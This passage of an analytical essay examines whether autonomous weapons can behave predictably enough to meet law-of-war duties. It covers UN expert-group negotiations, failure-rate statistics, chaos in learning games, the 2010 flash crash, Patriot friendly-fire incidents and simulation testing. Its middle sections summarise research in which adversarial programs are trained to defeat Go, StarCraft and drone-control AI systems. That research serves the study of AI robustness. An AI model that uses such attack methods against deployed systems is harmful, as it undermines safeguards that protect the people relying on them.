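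In that case the commander has to look for more information first, some of which may be easy to get. If a mission goes wrong 20 per cent of the time, the chance of 14 successful test missions in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent. Fourteen successes therefore support an upper limit of 20 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers need 36 successes in a row to lower that limit to 8 per cent, because 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. If 22 more test missions against the new jammer are feasible, the duty to take precautions gives the commander a strong reason to wait for them.

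If they are not feasible, the treaty's wording favours caution. The duty to refrain has no exception for information that was impossible to obtain, and the Galić test is based on what a reasonably well-informed person "could have expected", which suggests considering the upper part of the range. A commander would then need a reason to assume a lower figure. Supporters of reasonable judgement can reply that this turns a rule about expected harm into one about the worst plausible harm, and that the Galić judges were not considering ranges of this kind. No international court has settled the point for autonomous weapons.

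The range can also affect the military advantage. Jamming that sends munitions towards civilian transmitters probably sends them away from real radars. If jamming halves the military advantage, so that the attack would justify only two deaths, the highest acceptable failure rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent. A commander who considers only civilian harm and treats the advantage as fixed will overestimate how much uncertainty is acceptable.

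### How predictability left the UN text

Bruun and colleagues found that states mostly answered questions about what knowledge is required by saying that it depends on the context. They recommended that governments discuss concrete scenarios. UNIDIR held four scenario workshops during the UN expert group's final session, according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page on the meetings. In the negotiations, however, delegates argued mostly about general wording.

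The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS did not use the word "predictable", but it addressed foresight in two provisions. One banned the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The other, among the measures of human control, asked states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects.

The ban sets no standard of its own for how much a user must anticipate. It refers back to the law of war, and lawyers already dispute what that law requires on this point. Read strictly, the word "and" also extends the ban to a weapon whose effects the user can limit but cannot fully anticipate, such as the munitions released over an empty sea. The reference to what the law requires probably avoids that result, because the law does not require a commander to foresee which of several lawful targets a weapon will hit.

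By July 2026, the draft report again addressed predictability. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 of that month's draft contained the ban, and a separate provision required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Paragraph 39(c) also dealt with traceability and explainability, meaning roughly that people can reconstruct how the weapon reached a result and understand why.

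A commander could comply with the ban by choosing a suitable place for the munitions. The requirement of predictable functioning would have been harder to meet, because someone would have had to show that the munitions themselves behave predictably enough.

When delegates discussed the text on 2 September, the provision on predictability, now numbered 40(c), no longer included the word "adequately". According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a French proposal to restore it or use "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently". Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard the provision set. Australia said that a weapon has to be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law of war.

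The argument over the adverb is a smaller version of the legal dispute. Without the adverb, a government could read the provision as requiring complete predictability, which no weapon has. Including it makes the provision realistic but leaves open how much predictability is adequate. Australia's explanation is probably the best available answer, because it ties the amount to the decision a person has to make. In the radar example, the weapon would have to be predictable enough for a commander to tell whether the failure rate is above or below 8 per cent.

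Ukraine defended the provision as common sense, saying that any responsible user of a weapon wants it to be predictable and reliable. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law, and Peru and Panama also wanted to keep the requirements. Some delegations objected that these concepts do not correspond to existing legal duties.

In response to that objection, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security acknowledged that no treaty on the law of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but said that the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm presuppose that people can foresee the effects of an attack. Paragraph 32 already contained the idea, because predictability essentially means being able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The speaker suggested spreading the substance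 of paragraph 40(c) across other provisions, so that it would survive if governments could not agree on the paragraph itself.

The report that the group adopted two days later contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group also removed references to the design and development of weapons. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

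The adopted text appears to keep the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. The ban was in paragraph 32 in July and on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last evening, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that use the word "must". Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The group's chair, presenting the report to the preparatory meeting, described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

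If so, the governments kept the demand for foresight about a weapon's effects and dropped the separate demand that it function predictably. That is close to the view that reasonable judgement is enough. But the deletion does not permit commanders to use weapons whose effects they cannot foresee, because Articles 51 and 57 still apply, and the argument that those articles presuppose some foresight does not depend on the word "predictable". Governments that want a stricter standard can no longer cite the text in support, and their opponents can point out that the group considered the word and removed it.

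Another late change may make the required knowledge harder to obtain. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components, but the adopted text says "operating together" instead. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a separate weapon may strike, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. A commander who does not know whose sensors the weapon will use can hardly know how it will respond to jamming.

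According to the legal news service Jurist, the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed one. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and left open until the end of that period whether the instrument will be binding.

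## Whether behaviour against an adapting opponent can be predicted

Articles 51 and 57 require commanders to foresee the effects of an attack to some degree, whatever instrument governments agree on by 2028. Whether anyone can foresee those effects when the enemy adapts is mostly a technical question. Premise 3 says that nobody can. Its supporters may cite mathematics, experiments with game-playing programs and two well-documented accidents, but this evidence does not all support the same conclusion.

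### How the enemy's response enters the calculation

Take one munition from the radar example and the enemy crew of one jammer. Let w stand for the munition's state, which includes its position, its stored data and what it is doing. Let e stand for the enemy's state, which includes how strongly the jammer transmits and which radars are on. Two rules describe how these change from one minute to the next:

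w(t + 1) = F(w(t), e(t))

e(t + 1) = G(e(t), w(t))

F combines the munition's software with the physics of its flight. If the software is fixed, engineers can run it as often as they like and see what it does with any input. G is the enemy's way of responding, which the engineers do not know. They can calculate the munition's state one minute ahead from what they know now, but to calculate it two minutes ahead they need the enemy's next move, which depends on G.

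Suppose that in the first minute the jammer transmits weakly, which raises a civilian transmitter's score from 0.78 to 0.79, still below the attack threshold of 0.80. The program turns the munition away from the jamming and towards the valley where the transmitter stands. If the jammer's crew want to save power in the second minute, they change nothing and the score stays at 0.79. If they have noticed the turn and want to push the munition further away, they transmit more strongly and the score rises to 0.81. In the third minute, the munition flies past the transmitter if the score is 0.79 and dives on it if the score is 0.81, even though the software and the first minute are the same in both cases.

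An enemy with three choices each minute can produce 27 sequences of moves in three minutes and about 4 × 10²⁸ in an hour, far too many to test. Engineers may not have to test them all. If they could show that no jamming of any kind adds more than 0.01 to a civilian transmitter's score, the munition would not attack a civilian transmitter in any of those sequences, and the commander could ignore G. To predict the effects, engineers therefore need to know the most that the enemy's moves can do to the munition, rather than which moves the enemy will make. That maximum is difficult to establish for jamming that nobody has tried.

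If the software learns in use, F also changes during the mission, so the engineers would need to know the enemy's moves just to work out which program the munition was running by minute 50.

### Three sources of surprise

Autonomous weapons can behave unexpectedly even when no enemy is trying to fool them. A neural network may perform badly on inputs unlike its training data, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call brittleness. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for one setting can make it worse in others, including some that its training data covered. Bad weather or an unfamiliar model of civilian transmitter could cause such errors in the munitions. Since nobody has chosen these inputs to cause mistakes, an error rate measured over a representative sample of conditions is a reasonable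 guide to how often the munitions will err in use, and more varied training data should reduce the errors.

An enemy who searches for weaknesses chooses the inputs. Suppose that only one jamming signal in 10,000 pushes the transmitter's score over the threshold. A munition exposed to random jamming signals would hardly ever make this mistake. But an enemy who tries 10,000 random signals on a captured munition has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and can then use it every time. The average error rate in tests therefore gives the commander almost no assurance against such an attack.

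Two adapting systems can also drive each other into behaviour that their engineers did not intend, even when neither side is looking for a flaw in the other's software. The munitions change course because of the jamming, the jammer changes its signal in response, and the exchange continues faster than people can follow.

These problems call for different remedies, and each has a different kind of evidence. Mathematicians have mostly studied mutual adaptation, while experiments with games are mainly about the search for weaknesses.

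### Chaos in learning games

In mathematics, a system is chaotic if it follows exact rules but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so that long-range forecasts fail. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock–paper–scissors. Their two players adjust how often they choose each move according to how well it has done:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

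Here xᵢ is the frequency with which a player chooses move i. The model assumes that both players have perfect memories and learn in very small steps. It also assumes that the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A tie gives one player a payoff of ε and the other a payoff of −ε.

When ε is zero, the frequencies move in regular patterns. At 0.25, some starting points lead to chaos, and at 0.5 more do. Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary start. In the most chaotic run that Sato and colleagues list for ε = 0.25, small differences grow exponentially at an average rate of about 0.049 per unit of model time. An observer who knew the starting frequencies to within 0.001 would be wrong by about 0.1 after 94 units (ln 100 ÷ 0.049). Measuring the start ten times more accurately would extend the forecast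 by only 47 units.

If one player learns in a regular pattern, the other can extrapolate the pattern and exploit it. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore end up either in chaos or at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. The difference would matter to a commander because at an equilibrium the enemy's next move is uncertain but its probability is known, so the commander can calculate an expected loss.

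Chaos does not always spoil such a calculation. In this game, every path gives the players the same long-run average payoff as the equilibrium, although single rounds vary more. This resembles munitions whose routes are unpredictable but whose effects stay within known bounds. The result does not hold for all games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts it with its own model of many learners, in which even the long-run averages are worse than at equilibrium.

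Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, asked whether chaos is typical of more complicated contests. They gave each of two players 50 possible moves, drew the payoffs at random and simulated many such games. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each step:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix of moves

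The parameter α sets how quickly players forget. With α = 0.1, a result from ten steps ago has about 35 per cent of its original weight (0.9¹⁰). Another parameter sets how strongly players favour the moves with the highest scores.

Play generally settled down when the game was nearly zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It tended towards cycles or chaos when the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. A careful observer could still predict an opponent from past data in the simpler kinds of chaos, but no reasonable amount of data would be enough in the most complex kinds, where Galla and Farmer regard the behaviour as effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the model and found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added, which could be relevant when several swarms and jammers operate in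 the same area.

These models fit weapons only partly. Their players keep learning over many rounds, but a munition with frozen software learns nothing during its hour over the area. The theory therefore applies better to the longer contest between the engineers who retrain the munitions and those who reprogram the jammers. Even there, the models assume that players learn how well every move would have worked, including those they did not make, whereas armed forces often do not find out what their own strikes hit. The models also assume random payoffs, and the payoffs in a real war are not random.

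A fight over radars is close to zero-sum, because what helps one side usually hurts the other. In Galla and Farmer's model, being close to zero-sum favours stability if both sides soon discard old experience, as they might when jamming methods change every few weeks. But Sato and colleagues found chaos in an exactly zero-sum game whose players forget nothing. Memory loss does not guarantee stability, because *Coupled Replicator Equations* found cycles and chaos in a version of the same learning model that includes it.

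More recent results show intermediate cases. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) added persistent noise to the learning process and found that play does not generally settle. In one class of games, where incentives consistently push play back towards an equilibrium, play keeps wandering away but always returns and spends most of its time nearby. An analyst could then estimate how often each kind of behaviour occurs, but not when. Other games may lack this regularity. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a learning method that looks several steps ahead can stabilise small, otherwise unstable games. Engineers who use such a method in their own laboratory still cannot make the enemy use it.

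The theory shows that mutual adaptation can make behaviour unpredictable even when both sides follow simple, fully known rules. The theory alone cannot establish that any particular weapon and jammer will behave this way, because that would require knowing something about G.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go provide better evidence about an enemy who searches for weaknesses. For years, computers have played Go better than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

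Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's network to find how KataGo would play in any position, but could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early while behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took about 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against ending games early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

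So Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched version, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

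The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it, so KataGo's victories over strong players gave no hint of the weakness. KataGo's own estimates gave little warning either. It typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. This weakens the case for programming munitions to hold fire when their confidence is low, because a munition may assign high confidence to a deceptive signal. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the technique from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

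KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The adversary lost all 50 games against a later version that used a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

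| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | A retrained adversary won up to 92% of games; another, with a new trick, won 91% at 512 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had trained against | A new adversary won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits |
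| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits | A retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder, and the alternating rounds helped most when KataGo searched deeply, but the last adversary from those rounds still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of their defences withstood newly trained adversaries. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and reduced the success of the ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 recorded games, so the result does not show how their program would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

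The win rates do not carry over to weapons. The adversaries had a frozen copy of their opponent and could play as many games against it as their computers allowed. An enemy might do something similar with software extracted from a captured munition, but would otherwise have to try signals on munitions in flight and might not see the result. Attacks worked much less well without such access. The ring adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other strong programs that it had never met in training. However, a jammer's crew can vary the strength, timing, frequency and shape of a signal, which gives it more options than a Go player choosing from a limited set of legal moves.

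A program's success rate depends on who is trying to defeat it, and that much applies to weapons as well as to Go. The same version of KataGo could beat professionals and lose nearly every game to a specialised opponent. A commander who receives a single error rate for the munitions needs to know which enemy the engineers measured it against, and whether that enemy was looking for new ways to defeat them.

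### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack by agents that belonged to neither side. On four maps of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, these agents reduced a program's win rate from at least 95 per cent to at most 10 per cent. In one simulated driving task, they reduced the success rate from 100 to 12 per cent. An enemy might likewise disturb the munitions with transmitters that are neither radars nor jammers.

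*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a fighting game to test methods that train a program against a varied population of opponents. Wang and colleagues had hoped that such training would produce more robust programs than self-play. Most of the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but each eventually lost more than half the time to an opponent trained to beat it. Human players could also beat the programs fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well.

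An opponent may not need a long search beforehand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that uses the hands already played to adjust to the other player's habits, while remaining competitive against near-perfect play. The experiments used two small versions of poker and deliberately flawed opponents, so they show only that a program can learn to exploit an opponent during a contest.

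The most encouraging result comes from *ASGARD* (2026), which presents a defence for drones whose control commands an attacker has tampered with. The developers trained it on attacks against one command, pitch, and tested it on attacks against three others. The drone finished 77 per cent of its missions and crashed in 7 per cent, compared with 49 and 35 per cent under an earlier defence. Training can therefore protect against some attacks that it did not include. But an unfamiliar type of attack is a milder test than an attacker who studies the finished defence and trains to defeat it, which is how attackers beat the defences in Go.

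Published research on air combat has not settled whether behaviour against an adapting opponent can be predicted. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the simulated enemy aircraft stayed the same throughout training and evaluation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (November 2026) lists practice against adaptive opponents as future work. Governments may have secret results, and it is also unclear how much any simulated test can show.

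### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets provide a real case of automated systems driving one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day and then recovered much of the loss. Staff from two American regulators investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes the findings they released that September.

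The investigators traced the crash to a large trader who wanted to hedge against losses by selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them rapidly with one another. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

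The two rules from the radar example describe this well. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. The selling program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but the other computers increased the volume by reacting to its sales. Each followed a simple rule, and neither had to learn anything.

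Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business, and suggested that the rapid trading back and forth might not be the real cause. If so, the feedback mattered less than the investigators thought. Even if the official explanation is right, the danger was partly foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted the day or the depth of the fall, but a reviewer who read the program's instructions could have seen that selling without regard to price might do damage in a volatile market.

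CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new rules that required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The regulators did not try to predict the next crash. Such a rule limits the damage from interactions that nobody has foreseen, but it depends on an authority that every participant has to obey.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

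During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three crew members. Patriot was largely automatic, with human operators, and its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, judged it a substantial success in that role. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

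The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that several factors had contributed, including a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. The British board of inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria for classifying missiles. According to extracts posted in the pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the battery was in autonomous mode because of a problem with its communications equipment.

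*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US military investigators concluded the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. If so, people can follow their instructions and still kill the wrong people, because the designers expected a different war. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and that crews had learned to trust the software. The crews instead faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

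This imbalance makes even a very good classifier dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such mistakes in 41,000 flights. With nine correct detections, that would give 13 alarms, nearly a third of them false. In reality, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted friendly fire as 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of 11. The lower figure alone would have misled a commander about how likely an alarm was to be false.

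In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. This was a short chain of reactions between two systems on the same side, each treating the other as a threat.

The Patriot cases are weak evidence that adapting enemies make behaviour unpredictable, because the software followed fixed rules and no enemy was trying to make it shoot down friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The mistakes came from inputs outside the conditions the designers had in mind, and acting on what was already known could have reduced the danger.

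### Paul Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, draws a broader lesson from both cases. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and *Army of None* (2018), he starts, as Wallach did, from Perrow's idea of normal accidents, and adds that in war an enemy manipulates the system.

Scharre then asks how much damage a failing weapon can do before a person regains control. A human operator who notices a mistake may stop after one shot, while an autonomous weapon may go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons that share the same software can also fail together, so Corvinak argues that people should assess their combined risk.

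Copying matters because a shared flaw can make all 20 munitions fail together. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a civilian transmitter. The chance that all 20 do so is practically zero if their mistakes are independent, but 5 per cent if they share one flaw that the enemy's jamming triggers 5 per cent of the time. The expected number of such attacks is one in both cases, so a commander who looks only at that number will miss the difference.

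Scharre compares autonomous weapons on opposing sides to the trading algorithms in the flash crash. Rival armed forces do not show each other their algorithms, so neither can test how its weapons will interact with the enemy's. If the weapons began exchanging fire by mistake, the fighting could escalate before leaders understood what was happening, which Scharre calls a "flash war". No authority can make two armies pause the way an exchange can halt trading for five minutes.

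Scharre argues persuasively for keeping people able to intervene and for caution about weapons whose mistakes could spread. His argument is less complete as support for premise 3 because, like Wallach, he is mainly concerned with how large a disaster could be, whereas the commander of 20 munitions has to judge what one attack may be expected to do.

### Weapons with fixed software and narrow tasks

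Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that most of those in service today run fixed software on narrow tasks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking loitering munition from the late 1980s, as an autonomous weapon that behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. The Harpy does not learn, so it and a jammer cannot keep adapting to each other.

The reply is strong against the argument from chaos in learning games, at least for a single mission. It also shows that the commander's task is manageable if the weapon's criteria are as simple as those of an anti-radiation missile. The commander can't be sure whether enemy radar crews will switch off their sets, move them closer to civilians or put out decoys, but can work out what the weapon would do in each case.

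Fixed software is not always simple, however. KataGo was frozen in all the games it lost to Wang and colleagues' adversaries, and being frozen helped the attackers, because a trick that worked once would keep working. Weapons that use neural networks have also reached the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to select targets and that Russia has used widely in Ukraine. How much remains unpredictable therefore depends on the kind of software:

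| Munition | Unfamiliar inputs | An enemy searching for weaknesses | Mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fixed criteria | Engineers can describe most inputs that would trigger an attack | The enemy can use decoys and imitate the right signal | None by learning during a mission, though fixed responses can still feed on each other |
| Frozen neural network | Nobody can list all the inputs that would trigger an attack | A successful trick works repeatedly and on every copy | As above during a mission; engineers and enemy also adapt between updates |
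| Neural network that learns in use | As for the frozen network, and the answer changes during the mission | The enemy may also be able to teach the munition bad habits | Possible within a single mission |

Premise 3 is weakest for munitions with simple criteria and strongest for those that learn in use. The frozen network is the hardest case to judge. Engineers could predict its effects against an enemy who invents new signals only if they could show that no feasible jamming can push a civilian transmitter's score over the threshold. None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested came with an equivalent guarantee, even in a game with fixed rules where both players see the whole board.

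## Whether simulating the opponent can replace predictability

Engineers who cannot prove how a neural network will respond to every kind of jamming can still run it through thousands of simulated missions and count how often it strikes a civilian site. If the count is low and the simulated enemy resembles the real one, the commander does not need to know where each munition will be in minute 40. Supporters of simulation therefore deny premise 3 without claiming to predict any single mission. Their method is similar to that of weather forecasters, who run a model many times from slightly different starting points and report that it rained in, say, 30 per cent of the runs.

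Unlike an enemy, however, the weather does not adapt to defeat the forecast. Engineers can put F, the rule that governs the munition in the radar example, into a simulator, but they have to make assumptions about G, the rule for how the enemy responds. An opponent model is the set of enemy systems, tactics and countermeasures that engineers choose to represent.

### How engineers build and use a simulation

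For the munitions in the radar example, engineers can run the real software in the simulator, so the only parts of the munition they need to model are the airframe, engine and sensors. They also model the surroundings, and the simulator calculates which signals reach each munition's antenna at every moment of the mission, given the hills, the weather, the jamming and the positions of the radars, decoys and civilian transmitters.

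The simplest opponent model is a script in which, for example, a jammer switches on in minute ten and transmits at full power. A script cannot reveal failures that arise only when the munition and the jammer's crew react to each other. A reactive model follows a rule, such as raising the jammer's power whenever a munition comes within three kilometres. An adaptive model is a program that learns over many simulated missions how to mislead the munitions, as adversarial programs learned to beat KataGo at Go.

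Engineers can take ideas for these models from published scenarios. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) catalogues realistic situations in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons for targeting. A shared catalogue makes it easier for governments to compare their tests, but enemies can also read it.

The engineers then run many simulated missions, varying the weather, the starting positions and the enemy's choices. Simulation is much faster than flying. A hundred computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would finish 3,000 one-hour missions in 18 minutes. Flying the same missions with 20 munitions each would take 60,000 flights.

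Before anyone relies on the results, the engineers have to compare the simulator with live trials and write down the conditions under which the results hold. A useful statement for the commander might read: "The weapon, running software version 12, struck no civilian site in 3,000 simulated missions. This result holds for hilly country, ten listed types of jammer, and no more than six civilian transmitters."

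### What 3,000 missions without a failure establish

After 3,000 missions without a failure, as after 3,000 passed tests, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, but not that it is zero. This limit is about 3/n after n trials without a failure, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

This limit assumes that the simulated missions are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose the engineers divided the 3,000 missions equally among ten types of jammer. If the real enemy always uses the same type, only 300 of the simulated missions are relevant, and the upper limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The engineers would need 30,000 missions to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent for each type.

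The missions also have to be new to the software. If engineers correct every failure and repeat the same 3,000 missions until none goes wrong, they have shown that they fixed the failures they found, but little about how the software would perform on other missions.

Even a perfect sample covers only the enemies that someone has modelled. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the real enemy does something outside all the opponent models, and that nobody knows anything about how often the munitions would fail in that case. The commander then has to allow for the possibility that they would fail every time:

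0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

The ceiling on the failure rate is 5.1 per cent, about 50 times the figure from the simulation alone. Running more missions hardly lowers it:

| Simulated missions without a failure | 1% chance of an unmodelled enemy | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.10% | 5.10% | 10.09% |
| 30,000 | 1.01% | 5.01% | 10.01% |
| 300,000 | 1.001% | 5.001% | 10.001% |

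If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulation does not model the enemy system actually encountered, no number of runs can bring the upper bound on the risk below 5 per cent. A small improvement in intelligence about the enemy therefore helps more than a hundredfold increase in computing.

A 5.1 per cent ceiling on the chance of failure may still be low enough. In the simplified case where a failed mission kills all 50 people near the transmitters, it means at most about 2.5 expected deaths. If opening a gap in the air defences justifies up to four, the attack is proportionate even on the worst assumption about the unmodelled enemy. Without the simulation, the commander might have had no ceiling below 50. But if the chance of an unmodelled enemy is 10 per cent, the ceiling rises to about five deaths, and the attack is disproportionate on the same assumption. The decision then depends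 on intelligence officers' estimate of that chance, which the engineers cannot check from their results.

That estimate is hard to support with evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that surprises happen in fewer than 5 per cent of operations, an armed force would need a record of 59 comparable operations without a surprise, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Few armed forces have fought the same kind of enemy that often, and the enemy would have many chances to change over that many operations.

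### Comparing the simulator with live trials

A simulation can also mislead because the simulator itself is wrong. The Pentagon distinguishes three checks, which it calls verification, validation and accreditation. Verification establishes whether the programmers built the model they intended. Validation establishes whether the model matches reality closely enough for its purpose. In accreditation, an official accepts the model for a particular use. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued one manual on applying these checks to simulations used in operational testing and another on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

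A simulator may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. One that gets fuel consumption right while distorting radio signals can show how long the munitions will stay in the air but not what they will attack.

Counting strikes in live trials is a poor way to validate a simulator. Thirty live missions without a strike on a civilian site put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the strike rate, so they could not expose a simulator that predicts a rate of 0.1 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent. Engineers learn more by comparing the scores that munitions give possible targets in the simulator and in live flights. Suppose a jammed civilian transmitter scores 0.77 on average in the simulator and 0.79 in live flights. The munitions attack neither, because the threshold is 0.80. But the simulator is underestimating the score by 0.02, so a transmitter that scores 0.78 in the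 simulator could reach the threshold in reality. Engineers can detect this error in a few dozen flights, even if no munition strikes a civilian site.

Without a captured jammer, engineers still cannot use live trials to validate the part of the simulation that represents the enemy. They can only compare it with their own side's imitation of the enemy's equipment, and both may contain the same mistaken assumption.

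### The F-35 simulator

The American F-35 fighter is the best-documented example of how hard simulating an opponent is. It has a pilot, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its testers faced a similar problem. They wanted to know how it would fare against a modern enemy's weapons in wartime numbers, which a test range cannot easily provide. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the plan required 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, where real pilots in simulated cockpits fight together in a virtual battle.

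Analysts validated the simulation by comparing its data with data from flight tests. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, supplied tools for the comparison and examined the aircraft's individual systems as well as its sensor fusion, which combines sensor readings into one picture. This resembles comparing the munitions' scores instead of counting their strikes.

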